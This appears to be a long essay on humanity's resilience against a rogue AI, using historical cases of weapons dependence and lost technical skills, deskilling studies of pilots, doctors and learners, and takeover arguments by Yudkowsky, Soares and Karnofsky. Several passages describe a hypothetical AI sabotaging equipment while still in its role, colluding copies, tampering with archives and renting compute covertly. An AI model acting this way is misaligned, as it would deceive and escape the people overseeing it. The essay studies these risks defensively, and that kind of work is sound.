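Sources disagree about how well this worked. The CIA estimated that 15 of the 70 remaining F-14s were operational in July 1984, half as many as in September 1980. Air & Space Magazine puts the number at 40 in 1984 and 25 in 1986, and it attributes the decline to intensive flying and a lack of qualified maintenance staff rather than a lack of spare parts. The CIA may have counted too few, because its analysts worked partly from overhead images and assumed that aircraft in shelters with no visible activity around them could not fly (*Operational Status of Iranian Aircraft*, 1984). But the magazine relied on former pilots, who had reason to be proud of their record, and it acknowledges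 that people tampered with the air force's files. By either count, a large part of the fleet was not operational.

Iran also made the aircraft last by using them less. Commanders kept most F-14s back to protect oil terminals and other important sites, where one or two of them could make an Iraqi formation turn around. The air force could still deter attacks, but the CIA judged that it could no longer sustain attacks of its own. The agency thought that even with a new supplier, Iran would need three to five years to field an effective air force.

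Iran still had about 24 F-14s in service in 2019, according to The National Interest's *Made in USA* (2019). In March 2026, 47 years after the revolution, Israeli aircraft bombed their base at Isfahan, and Michigan Public's *Airstrikes may have destroyed Iran's last F-14s, ending a long, strange saga* (2026) reports that none may be left. Estimates of how many could still fly before the strikes range from a few to 25, according to Portal Obronny's *Koniec legendy F-14 Tomcat w Iranie?* (2026).

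### When dependence became subjection

| | Suppliers | Work done at home | When supply stopped | Time to substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Native peoples: guns and powder** | Rival empires, colonies and Native middlemen | Basic repairs, lead shot | Smugglers and other traders kept selling | Often short while suppliers competed |
| **Japan: matchlocks** | Foreign traders | Complete guns | Made little difference to gunmaking | About a year |
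| **Ethiopia: rifles** | Five European states | Some alterations | Other states sold more | Short, because trade with them had begun |
| **Argentina: Exocets** | France | Installation | Five missiles, then none | Longer than the war |
| **Iran: F-14s** | United States | Overhauls and simple parts | Fewer aircraft, used sparingly | No full substitute in 47 years |

Having rival suppliers protected buyers better than anything except making the weapons themselves. But it worked only if the suppliers had different goals and the buyer had something they wanted. Menelik could help France limit Italian power, and the Choctaws could supply deerskins until deer became scarce.

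Where there was no second supplier, stockpiles and repair skills bought time. Suppose a country has S units of something it can no longer import. It uses u units a month and can make, salvage or smuggle m units a month. If u is greater than m, the stock lasts for

$$T = \frac{S}{u-m}$$

months. With invented figures of 600 units and a use of 50 a month, the stock lasts a year. If the country can obtain 20 a month from other sources, it lasts 20 months. If the country also cuts its use to 30 a month, it lasts five years. Iran did both of these things. Argentina began with five missiles and had no way to obtain more, so it needed a short war.

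How long a stock lasts depends on its scarcest part. Iran had to stop using its Phoenix missiles in 1986 because it lacked thermal batteries. A stock is enough only if it lasts until the buyer has found a substitute or the danger has passed. Japan's smiths learned to make guns while the people who had brought them posed no threat, but Iran had to train mechanics during a war, after its own government had purged the armed forces.

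Societies that depended on others for weapons and machines were subjugated when several of these protections failed together, as they did for the Choctaws in White's account. Five cases can't show how much each protection contributed, because the societies also differed in population, geography and the strength of their enemies.

### How far does the comparison apply to AI?

A country in conflict with an AI that it relies on would be closer to Iran's position than to Ethiopia's, because its opponent would be the supplier and would know the equipment better than the people trying to keep it running. But an F-14 had no aims of its own, so once Iranian mechanics had repaired one, Iran could use it. An AI that scheduled maintenance, ordered parts and diagnosed faults could do what the Hughes employees did to the missiles, at many sites at once and while still in its role.

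People could still switch suppliers, as Menelik did, if several companies offered AI systems of similar ability. Two products built on the same model would not count as two suppliers, since a fault in the model's goals would affect both. Even independent AIs would be of little use as rival suppliers if they gained more from cooperating with each other than from selling to people. Native buyers benefited from colonists who broke their own governments' laws for profit, but copies of one AI with the same goals might include no such defectors.

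The people on both sides of these cases were also about equally intelligent. A Japanese smith could take a musket apart and understand nearly all of it. The CIA knew the aircraft Iran had bought in detail but still underestimated what Iranian mechanics could do with them. An AI much more capable than people might foresee and block their improvisations, and it would have no reason to teach them how to make the parts they couldn't work out themselves.

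In other respects, people who depend on AI are better off than those who depended on foreign weapons. Unlike a missile, a model can be used repeatedly. Anyone with a copy of an open-weight model can keep using it without the developer's permission as long as they have working chips and electricity. That helps only if people trust the model they have, and a rogue AI would have the same advantage.

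Robots could end the leverage people get from their labour, much as the loss of the deer ended the Choctaws' leverage in White's account.

For a hosted model, the main protection is a second supplier and staff who have practised switching to it. If copies of a rogue AI were scattered, people would be the ones trying to impose an embargo, by denying it computing power and money. Colonial governments could not stop their own officers from selling gunpowder to the enemy, so governments may also struggle to stop every data centre from renting chips to a customer who pays well and hides its identity.

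If AI is embedded in the economy, Iran's experience suggests that people could keep a much smaller version of that economy running for a long time by salvaging equipment, rationing its use and making simple parts. Hospitals and water systems can't be held in reserve as fighter aircraft can, so a country would have to decide in advance which services to keep running.

None of the five buyers faced anything like a superior AI with its own industry. The nearest parallel is the end of the gun trade in North America, when Native nations had lost most of their rival suppliers and the United States no longer needed their furs. The United States defeated them even though many still had good weapons.

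## Can a society keep technical knowledge that it no longer uses?

The mechanics who kept Iran's F-14s flying worked on them continuously for decades. By contrast, people in a country that handed a task over to AI would stop doing the work, and might need the skill again long after anyone had last practised it. Their manuals, drawings and software could survive in an archive, but the history of nuclear weapons suggests that these would not be enough to recover the skill.

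### What documents leave out

*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) argues that the world could partly forget how to make nuclear weapons. If design work stopped and the designers trained no successors, a country that later wanted these weapons would have to reinvent much of the technology, even though the physics textbooks would survive.

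The missing part would be tacit knowledge. Some of it is unwritten only because nobody has taken the trouble to record it, and an organisation could do so before its experts leave. The rest is hard to put into words. *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, Mackenzie and Spinardi's newspaper summary of their study, gives the example of riding a bicycle, which most people can do and few can explain. They say that even an experienced scientist sometimes needs face-to-face teaching or long trial and error to repeat a colleague's procedure.

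Their evidence comes from the spread of the atomic bomb. Physicists in the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first one, expected the hard part to be producing plutonium or enriched uranium. The physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the laboratory at Los Alamos because designing the weapon would be too easy. Los Alamos eventually needed several thousand staff, many of them for engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated. In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the bomb. Soviet designers set out to copy it and took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. Britain also tried to copy the bomb. Although several British scientists had worked on the original, the British effort took longer than the Manhattan Project and produced a different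 design.

The Soviet delay is weaker evidence than it looks. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge that producing plutonium in a country devastated by war took a massive effort. The first Soviet production reactor started up only in June 1948, 14 months before the first test, so even designers with perfect instructions would have had to wait for the plutonium.

Their interviews with American designers give more direct evidence about tacit knowledge. The weapons laboratories had simulation programs of up to a million lines of code, but the designers insisted that the work still required human judgement. At most a few dozen people in the United States were fully experienced in it, and their number was falling fast.

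Mackenzie and Spinardi don't claim that the forgetting would be complete. They think people willing to take shortcuts could build a crude device fairly quickly. The same may be true of other technologies, so a society could recover a poor version of what it had lost much sooner than a good one.

### How the United States lost Fogbank

Fogbank is the code name of a secret material in the W76, a warhead that American submarines carry. The Y-12 plant in Tennessee made Fogbank until 1989, then closed the production line and later dismantled it. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency in charge of American warheads, began a programme to extend the W76's life and needed more Fogbank. According to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by Congress's auditors, the agency had kept few records of the process, and almost everyone with expertise in it had retired or left. The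 only equipment left was a pilot plant for making small test quantities.

NNSA recognised the danger and sensibly planned to build a new factory early enough to leave two years for relearning the process, use the pilot plant for experiments in the meantime, and consider an easier substitute. But the factory, Y-12's first new manufacturing facility in 30 years, opened about a year late, partly because the agency and its contractor disagreed about safety rules. That halved the time for relearning. The agency also temporarily moved money from the pilot plant to other weapons. It abandoned the substitute because it was confident that it could make Fogbank again, and because the Navy preferred a material that had been through nuclear tests.

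In March 2007 the agency found problems in the final batches. An emergency effort called Code Blue failed to solve them by September, when the first refurbished warhead was due, and NNSA finished that warhead a year late. GAO puts the extra cost at $69 million. NNSA spent $22 million on fixing production and $23 million on developing the substitute after all. The other $24 million kept the Pantex plant in Texas on standby, which included maintaining the skills of the technicians waiting to assemble the warheads.

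The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*, drawing on a 2009 article in a Los Alamos journal, traces the problem to an impurity. The old purification method had left traces of it in an ingredient. These slightly changed the material's structure, and a later production step depended on that change. Nobody had tested for this or written it down, because nobody had known that it mattered. When staff reconstructed the process from historical records, modern purification removed more of the impurity, which made the product worse. Once they understood the cause, they worked out how much impurity the process needed and added it on purpose.

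The original workers did not have this knowledge, even tacitly, so interviewing all of them before they retired might not have uncovered it. Staff on a production line that never stopped would have had a better chance of finding it, because if quality had dropped just after a change in purification, they would have known where to look. When production restarted, the building, the equipment and the people had all changed as well, which made the cause harder to identify.

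In a statement reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), NNSA denied that it had forgotten the recipe. It blamed the difficulty of rebuilding a closed factory, which the retirements had made worse. The Center argued that GAO had found terrible management, not a lack of expertise. Better management would probably have saved time and money. But an agency has lost something if its recipe no longer yields a usable product, even if the written recipe is complete. NNSA had this trouble despite having ample money, three weapons laboratories to call on and no opponent trying to stop it.

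### How many learners does a skill need?

The United States lost Fogbank by closing a factory, but a skill can also decay while people are still practising it. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, modelled how this could happen. In each generation, everybody tries to copy the most skilled person. Most fall short, but a few do better than their teacher through luck or insight, and the next generation copies the best of them. Average skill changes each generation by

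$$\Delta \bar{z} = -a + b\,(0.577 + \ln N)$$

where a is the loss in copying, meaning how far a typical learner falls short of the teacher, b is the spread of the learners' results, and N is the number of learners. The number 0.577 is Euler's constant, which comes from the lopsided bell curve that Henrich assumes for the results. More learners help because the best of a large group will probably be better than the best of a small one. But each doubling of the group adds the same amount, about 0.69b, whether it grows from 50 to 100 or from 50,000 to 100,000.

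A skill holds steady when the change is zero, which gives a minimum number of learners:

$$N^{*} = e^{\,a/b - 0.577}$$

The skill needs about 616 learners to persist if a is seven times b, and about 4,550 if a is nine times b. A modest increase in difficulty therefore multiplies the number of learners needed by more than seven. As a result, a shrinking population would lose its most complex skills first and could keep or even improve the simple ones.

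Henrich built the model to explain what happened in Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia at the end of the last ice age. He argues that over roughly 8,000 years Tasmanians lost valuable technologies, probably including bone tools, cold-weather clothing, nets, barbed spears and boomerangs. About 4,000 people lived on the island when Europeans arrived, although estimates vary. If all of them had been learners, a skill with a ratio of seven would have improved with each generation, while one with a ratio of nine would have slowly declined. These ratios are illustrations, since nobody has measured a or b for any Tasmanian skill.

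### Did Tasmanians forget, or did they stop needing the tools?

Bone tools last in the ground, so archaeologists can tell that they went out of use, but nets, wooden spears and skins usually rot. Some of the losses on Henrich's list are therefore inferred from what people on the mainland had.

The anthropologist Dwight Read objected in 2006 that Tasmanian technology may have been adequate for the way people lived. Henrich defended his approach against this critique in *Understanding Cultural Evolutionary Models* (2006). If Read is right, the Tasmanians' simpler tools were a sensible choice rather than a sign of failed copying. But people who drop a skill because they have no use for it still lack it when the need returns, and most skills would disappear this way once an AI did the work.

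Krist Vaesen and three colleagues made a broader criticism in 2016. They found little reason to believe that population size explains the changes in technology that archaeologists have identified, in Tasmania or elsewhere. One of their objections is that people in small societies often learn from their parents, whereas the learners in Henrich's model all copy the best practitioner. The assumption matters because if each learner copied somebody at random, average skill would change by −a + 0.577b per generation, however many learners there were. Henrich and others replied that the critics had ignored findings that link population size to rates of innovation.

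The dispute leaves the Tasmanian explanation in doubt. The arithmetic still shows that, to keep a difficult skill, a group of learners must have enough people and be able to tell who is best at it.

### Getting a skill back from somebody else

Small groups can also lose a skill through bad luck. *Cultural Innovations and Demographic Change* (Richerson, Boyd and Bettinger, 2009) notes that complex technology tends to disappear from small populations through random loss or incomplete teaching. The Polar Inuit of north-west Greenland, a group of perhaps 200 people in the nineteenth century, are one example. Henrich's *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) recounts how an epidemic killed many of the older people who knew how to make kayaks, bows and arrows, and fish spears. The survivors did without them for decades, although these tools would have brought in more food.

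The Polar Inuit had stopped making kayaks and some other tools by the 1860s, when Inuit migrants from Baffin Island taught them the skills again. The cause of the loss is uncertain, because scarce driftwood and long seasons of sea ice may have contributed by making kayaks less worth building. But the Polar Inuit had lived beside the same sea without reinventing the kayak, and they adopted it again soon after meeting people who could show them how.

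Britain had a similar experience with nuclear submarines. The shipyard at Barrow-in-Furness launched the last of its Vanguard-class submarines in 1998 and began building HMS Astute, the first of the next class, in 2001. The gap in design work was longer, and by then the yard had shed most of its workforce. The Ministry of Defence had also cut its own engineering staff and left more of the design to the contractor, so it was less able to notice that the project was going wrong. In 2003 Britain turned to Electric Boat, an American submarine builder, whose engineers helped complete the design. Astute entered service in 2010, several years late and far over budget.

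Lost skill was only part of the problem. The yard was also learning to use new design software, and the original contract had been too optimistic. *Learning from Experience* (2011), a study of the programme by the American research organisation RAND, treated the gap in design and construction as one of the main causes. Britain, like the Polar Inuit, recovered with help from people who had kept using the skills, in this case from the United States, which had never stopped building submarines.

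### What can archives, apprentices and small factories preserve?

An archive preserves measurements, drawings and recipes that would be very hard to work out again. NNSA's staff could not have reconstructed Fogbank nearly as quickly without historical records, even though the records were incomplete. But records are most useful to people who are still doing related work. The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson (2005) describes how, after the United States stopped nuclear testing in 1992, weapons scientists tried to use modern physics to interpret test data from the 1950s and 1960s that had sat in filing cabinets for decades. Even as specialists in the same field, they found this difficult. A Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) magazine about knowledge accordingly covers new ways of teaching weapons work as well as the laboratory's collections.

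Apprenticeship can pass on judgement and manual skill, but it has to start before the experts leave, and they may leave sooner than their ages suggest. Suppose a plant closes that has 60 specialists, with ages spread evenly between 25 and 65. Eleven years later, about 43 of them would still be under 65. Yet 11 years after Y-12 made its last Fogbank, almost all the experts had gone. Specialists whose work has ended take other jobs or retire early, so keeping them available means giving them work. Their skills also need to be checked, because designers who can't test their designs may pass on mistakes to their apprentices.

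Continued small-scale production preserves the most knowledge. It gives apprentices real work, keeps suppliers in business, and can reveal unknown dependencies, such as Fogbank's dependence on an impurity. An idle plant preserves less. The Fogbank pilot plant survived the closure, but NNSA still had to relearn the process. Staff discovered that certain techniques had a large effect on quality only after NNSA paid for more work at the plant in 2004. Even small-scale production may not reveal problems that appear only at full scale.

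Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, asks how a state could make disarmament hard to reverse. He proposes dismantling the whole system of materials, skills, institutions and shared meanings that supports the weapons, and letting tacit knowledge erode. Anybody who wants to preserve a technology has to maintain the same things. Factories, suppliers and training programmes cost money every year, which is why organisations drop them even after an earlier lapse has proved expensive. In 2020, a GAO official told Congress that future American warheads would need explosives that NNSA had not produced at scale since 1993, according to The War Zone.

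### Does Henrich's model apply to written knowledge and machines?

Writing greatly changes the numbers in Henrich's model, which assumes that learners copy a living person. An engineer can also learn from the best work of people who died long ago. Good records reduce the loss in copying, and so do computer-controlled machine tools, which repeat the same cut every time. If records and tools together lowered the ratio of a to b from nine to five, the number of learners needed would fall from about 4,550 to 83.

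On the other hand, modern technology divides knowledge among many more specialists. A country of 60 million people may have only a few dozen learning a particular job, and N should count only those learners. With 36 learners, a skill persists only if the ratio is below about 4.2. Machine tools also shift part of the problem to the people who have to know how to make and repair them.

In the model, having more learners helps preserve a skill because they can recognise and copy the best practitioner. This may also fail for a skill kept for an emergency that never comes, because it is hard to tell who is best at it. Learners can judge a kayak builder by whether the kayak floats, but without realistic tests of an emergency skill, they might do no better than copying somebody at random, and having more learners would not help.

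The formula is no use for a skill that nobody is learning, which is the most likely result of full automation. Recovery then depends on how long the skill has gone unused and who can help to restore it. If a company had to withdraw a hosted model a year or two after staff handed over their work, most of the former staff could come back, and records would supply the details. Recovery would be harder if the AI had been embedded in the economy for 30 years, because few people who had done the work would be left, and they would have been young and inexperienced when they stopped.

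A country that lost a skill might not be able to relearn it from another country. The Polar Inuit and the British shipyard both found teachers because somebody elsewhere had kept up the skill. If every country handed the same tasks to AI within the same decade or two, they could all lose the skills those tasks require. A country that kept a small industry going could then be valuable to the rest.

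An AI could be a good teacher. If companies train AI on the unwritten skills of chip factories, as Cotra expects, the fullest record of those skills might end up inside AI systems. People who had withdrawn one system could then learn from another that they still trusted. But if the conflict were with the AI that held the knowledge, they would have to depend on their opponent to teach them.

Scattered copies of a rogue AI could tamper with digital archives on the networks they reached. A small change would be enough to make a record useless, since even a trace of impurity determined whether Fogbank, a material used in US nuclear warheads, worked. Printed copies would be harder to alter, and people who still did the work would be more likely to notice an error. Even a perfectly preserved skill might be of little use against a superior AI with its own industry. Japan's gunsmiths preserved the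 skill of making matchlocks for two centuries, while weapons elsewhere improved.

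## Is the use of AI already weakening human skills?

Y-12 struggled to make Fogbank again because nobody had done the work for years. Automation, by contrast, usually leaves an operator in the control room to watch the machine and take over if it fails. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) argued that people can't do what this role requires. Engineers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator the rest, including rare and difficult faults. They also remove the routine work that would have kept the operator skilled enough to handle those faults.

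Bainbridge took her main examples from process plants. When an experienced operator changes a plant's output, it moves smoothly to the new level after a few adjustments. A novice overcorrects, and the output swings above and below the target. An expert who has only monitored automatic controls for years may now perform like the novice. He also has to take over when something has already gone wrong, which requires more skill than usual, and he may not be able to tell whether the swings come from the fault or from his own overcorrections.

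Knowledge fades too, because people most easily recall what they use often. Operators who ran plants by hand kept a picture of the plant's current state in their heads, and some arrived up to half an hour before their shift to build it. An operator who takes over from an automated system in an emergency starts without that picture. Operators can't solve this by watching the machine more closely, because even highly motivated people can't concentrate for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens.

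Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would lack those skills. She suggested that operators run the plant by hand briefly each shift, or practise on a simulator. The most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice at work.

### What airline pilots forget

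Airliners were highly automated long before modern AI, so pilots show what many years of automation can do to skill. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 working airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different parts of the automation switched off. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flight hours, nearly three-quarters of them in aircraft with a computer that tracks the plane's position and guides it along a programmed route.

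The pilots' manual control was mostly intact. Only two of the 16 said they ever practised with all the automatic flying aids off, but the group kept to the assigned course, height and speed most of the time. They did worse at tasks that required thinking. When they had to navigate without the computer, seven misjudged the point at which a pilot must abandon a landing, and six flew the wrong heading afterwards. Only one completed the exercise without any such error.

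The researchers also introduced three instrument faults and disabled the automatic warnings. Nearly all the pilots noticed something was wrong, but 12 followed a faulty altimeter away from their assigned height. When the airspeed readings failed, 15 flew on until the stall warning went off. Pilots who said they practised puzzling instrument readings in training did no better than the rest. Casner and colleagues suggest this training may cover only a few familiar failures.

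Nobody had tested these pilots before they started using automation, and the study had no comparison group that had flown without it. The study therefore shows what experienced pilots couldn't do, but it didn't measure how much ability they had lost. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more often also made more navigation errors, so inattention may be part of the explanation.

### Three months of AI in colonoscopy

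*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) includes a measurement from before the doctors began using AI to help spot adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. It measures the detection rate, which is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

Budzyń and colleagues studied 1,443 patients at four Polish centres who had colonoscopies without AI, either in the three months before the centres introduced it or in the three months after. The share of patients in whom doctors detected an adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the true fall could be small or very large.

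The patients examined before and after the AI was introduced were different people, which matters because adenomas are much more common in older patients and in men. But according to HMP Global Learning Network, an analysis that adjusted for age and sex still showed 31 per cent lower odds of finding an adenoma afterwards. Other changes, such as a heavier workload, could have contributed. In a media release published by Scimex, the researchers stress the limits of an observational study.

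Detection depends on effort as well as skill. A doctor used to software that points out growths may search less carefully without it, but might soon search carefully again if the software were gone for good. Three months of data can't distinguish a temporary lapse in effort from a lasting loss of skill, or show what happens after ten years.

### Learning with the answers at hand

Randomised experiments give better evidence of cause, though so far over much shorter periods. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three of them with 1,222 people recruited online. In the first, one group worked through 12 fraction problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar, ready to give the answer to anyone who asked. The other group had no help. The researchers then removed the AI without warning, and everybody tried the same three problems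 alone. The other two experiments followed a similar plan, one with fractions and one with reading comprehension. These were the results on the final problems:

| | People analysed | Solved, after using AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fractions, first experiment** | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| **Fractions, second experiment** | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
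| **Reading** | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. The researchers left out anybody who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, which removed weak participants who had worked alone but not those who had copied answers from the AI. In the second experiment they screened participants with a test beforehand instead, and the gap shrank from 17 points to 6. The difference in skipped problems was small enough to be due to chance.

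In the second experiment, 61 per cent of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, and these participants solved 65 per cent of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or explanations solved 76 per cent, about as many as people who never had the AI. But participants chose how to use the AI, so the hint group may have differed in other ways.

Each session lasted about a quarter of an hour and the test came immediately afterwards, so Liu and colleagues can't say whether the effect lasts until the next day or builds up over years. Pay didn't depend on the results, which gave participants little reason to struggle with a hard problem. The people without AI had also just practised, while many in the other group had copied answers. Much of the gap may therefore exist because people using AI didn't learn during the session, rather than because they lost an ability they already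 had.

In a 2026 trial by Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin, programmers had to use an unfamiliar software library, as they might at work, some with AI help and some without. Those who had used AI understood the library less well afterwards and were worse at finding errors in code, and on average they weren't significantly faster. Liu and colleagues count this trial among the studies with small samples. The trial tested how well people learned one new tool, so it can't show whether experienced programmers lose what they already know.

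### When an organisation removes the software

All these studies tested individuals, but organisations can lose a skill even if some people outside them still have it. In 2018 Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues described a firm that withdrew its accounting software and found that its staff could no longer do the work. The loss had gone unnoticed while the software did the job.

Frimpong (2026) cites this case in *AI Debris*, a paper about what remains after an organisation removes an AI system. He thinks managers often expect human ability to return by itself, but they may find that they have too few skilled staff, that tacit knowledge has gone and that people no longer trust their own judgement. Procedures designed around the AI may also stay in place.

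One case can't show how common this is, and researchers seldom get the access they need to study it. Frimpong gives the example of Amazon, which abandoned a recruiting tool that had learned to mark down applications from women. Reporters documented the bias, but no independent account shows how years of seeing the tool's scores affected the recruiters' judgement.

A firm that has lost an accounting skill can buy different software, or hire people who still practise the skill elsewhere, as long as other firms haven't handed over the same work.

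### A model of delegation and skill

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, try to predict when skill loss would become severe. In their model, H is human capability, from 0 for none to 1 for full competence, and D is the share of tasks that people delegate to AI. Capability changes over time according to

$$\frac{dH}{dt} = \alpha (H+\varepsilon)(1-H)(1-D) - \beta H D$$

The first term represents learning. It contains 1 − D because people learn only from the tasks they still do. Beginners learn slowly because they have little to build on. The speed of learning is α, and ε is a small number that lets people start again from nothing. The second term represents forgetting, which happens at a rate β and increases with delegation.

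Delegation changes as well:

$$\frac{dD}{dt} = D(1-D)\left[\gamma (K-H) + \delta \bar{D}\right]$$

Here K is the AI's capability on the same scale as H, and D̄ is the average delegation among the people around an individual. People delegate more when the AI is better than they are and when others delegate. The constants γ and δ set the strength of these two influences. Together the equations form a loop in which people who delegate become less capable and so have more reason to delegate.

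The first equation gives a simple result if delegation stays fixed and ε is small enough to ignore. Capability then settles at

$$H = 1 - \frac{\beta D}{\alpha (1-D)}$$

or at zero if this is negative. Suppose people do a fifth of their tasks themselves, so that D is 0.8. If they learn 20 times as fast as they forget, they keep 80 per cent of full capability. If they learn eight times as fast, they keep half, and at four times or less they eventually lose almost everything. The amount of practice people need therefore depends heavily on the skill, which fits the pilots, who could still control the aircraft but had trouble navigating.

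Park and colleagues then simulated 100 people over 200 time steps, with some random variation between them. Human capability stayed above 0.8 as long as K was below 0.8. It fell to 0.59 when K was 0.85, 0.16 at 0.90 and less than 0.05 at 0.95. They call the point of steepest decline, at about 0.85, a critical threshold. The threshold ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 when they changed the other numbers in the simulation.

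The threshold at 0.85 arises in the simulation because chance pushes some people into delegating so much that their skill keeps falling, and social pressure leads others to do the same. In the equations alone, without random variation, fully skilled people who delegate nothing stay that way for any K below 1.

### Which parts of the model come from data?

The forgetting rates come from measurements, but each is based on very little data. For colonoscopy, Park and colleagues convert a 21 per cent fall in detection over 12 weeks into a forgetting rate of 2 per cent a week. A model with one adjustable number can always match one observation. If doctors forgot at that rate and delegated everything, they would lose about 65 per cent of their ability in a year, which nobody has observed.

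For pilots, the model treats a 38 per cent failure rate as a 38 per cent loss of capability, which assumes that nearly all of them would once have passed. The figure appears to match the six out of 16 pilots who flew the wrong heading in the 747 simulator, and nobody knows how those six would have done earlier in their careers.

Park and colleagues also fitted the first equation to school mathematics results from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022, using internet adoption in place of delegation. The fit is close, but many other things changed in schools over those years, and using the internet is very different from handing a job to AI. The researchers accept that the comparison can't establish a cause. They also acknowledge that the threshold follows from the structure of their equations, and call it a hypothesis.

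To apply the threshold to real systems, Park and colleagues divide an AI's test scores by those of human experts. GPT-4 reached 0.86 in March 2023, and GPT-4.1 reached 0.96 in 2025. If these figures are taken literally, AI passed the dangerous level years ago. They concede, however, that such tests may overstate how well AI does real work and that people's skills could take a long time to respond.

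Their warning about recovery is too pessimistic even on their own assumptions. They write that a society that delegated for a decade would need centuries of practice to recover. In a supplement, they estimate that people with no skill would take about 2,000 time units without AI to regain half of full capability, if α is 0.05 and ε is 0.01. But learning speeds up as skill returns, and solving the equation with these values gives about 92 units. If a unit is a month, recovery would take less than eight years rather than 167, though that would still be far too long in an emergency.

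### Would one day a week without AI be enough?

Park and colleagues claim that people would keep most of their ability if they did 20 per cent of tasks without AI, for example by working without it one day a week. Their own simulation doesn't support this. With K at 0.9, it gives these long-run levels of human capability:

| Share of tasks that people must do without AI | Human capability (1 = full) |
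|---|---|
| None | 0.16 |
| 10% | 0.22 |
| 20% | 0.31 |
| 30% | 0.42 |
| 40% | 0.53 |

One day a week nearly doubles capability, but people still have less than a third of full competence. They need two days a week to keep slightly more than half.

Breakdowns have a similar effect. Capability settles at 0.13 if the simulated AI never fails, and at 0.35 if it is unavailable a quarter of the time. This agrees with Bainbridge's point that the most reliable machines leave people with the least practice. But she thought making a computer fail more often on purpose would be a mistake, because operators would stop trusting it. Scheduled practice avoids that problem, and the US aviation regulator already encourages airlines to let pilots fly by hand when they aren't busy.

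What people practise matters as much as how long they practise. The model has a single number for capability, so it counts a day of routine work the same as a day spent on rare faults. Bainbridge argues that operators will need to handle the rare faults, and the pilots' results suggest that rehearsing a few familiar ones isn't enough. Operators would need to practise on problems they hadn't seen before. This kind of practice costs more than an ordinary day without AI, and employers may be reluctant to pay for it.

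### How many people need to keep the skill?

People have given up skills to machines before without becoming less capable overall. Someone who stops doing long division can spend the time on harder mathematics. Park and colleagues tested this idea with a two-skill version of their model. When people put the time they saved on one skill into the other, their average capability rose slightly, but the gain disappeared once AI was good at both. The new skill may also be of no use in a conflict with the AI. For example, an engineer's skill at directing an AI would be of little help once that AI was removed.

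AI could also build skill if it made people do more of the thinking. In a 2025 experiment, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues found that school students who practised mathematics with GPT-4 scored 17 per cent lower in a later exam without it. Another version, designed as a tutor, gave hints instead of answers. Park and colleagues write that this version eliminated the loss, while Liu and colleagues say it only reduced it. AI might also be able to invent a new fault every day for plant operators to practise on, which would give them more experience of emergencies than they ever got from running the plant by hand.

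The strongest reason for optimism is that resisting an AI doesn't require everybody to be skilled. A few hundred engineers who work without AI every week could be more useful in a crisis than 10,000 who half remember how to. Averages such as those in the colonoscopy study are weak evidence of whether such a group exists. In Park and colleagues' simulation, people who delegated little kept their ability while the average fell.

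But those experts have to be trained, and beginners learn on simple cases. If AI takes over those cases, a profession can seem to have enough experts until its older members retire. The number of experts needed varies with the job. A country needs doctors in every hospital but has only a few control rooms for its power grid.

The colonoscopy result suggests that if a company withdrew a hosted model, staff who soon returned to their old work might be noticeably worse at it at first. In a conflict with scattered copies of a rogue AI, programmers who could find software faults without help from an AI they didn't trust would be scarce. Shen and Tamkin's trial is a reason to worry about how the next generation of programmers will learn this skill.

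Studies of three months of colonoscopies and fifteen minutes of fractions can't show how people would cope without an AI that had been embedded in the economy for decades. The pilots are the closest comparison, and most of them made serious mistakes even though they had learned to navigate by hand. Even constant practice would help little against a superior AI with its own industry.

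## Does the side that knows more always win?

People who kept all their skills might still lose to an AI that understood far more than they did. Two well-known arguments for why they would lose are based on technology that people could not foresee and on how many AIs could run at once.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nate Soares, its president, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superintelligence would win with technology that nobody had prepared for. A superintelligence is an AI far better than people at every kind of thinking. They think that losing control is the default outcome of building superhuman AI, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025). Their main example is biology. Timothy Lee's review of the book, Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*,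 quotes their guess that a superintelligence would need less than a week to "crack the secrets of DNA". They reason that a tree is already a factory that copies itself and turns air into wood, so an AI that understood biochemistry well enough could grow factories of its own.

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, does without such inventions. In Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), he assumes AIs that can do roughly what a skilled person can do from a remote computer. Training an AI takes far more computing than running it, so whoever trained one could use the same chips to run a great many copies. Karnofsky assumes 10³⁰ operations for the training and 10¹⁴ operations a second for each copy, which gives

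$$\frac{10^{30}}{10^{14}} = 10^{16}\ \text{seconds} \approx 300\ \text{million years}$$

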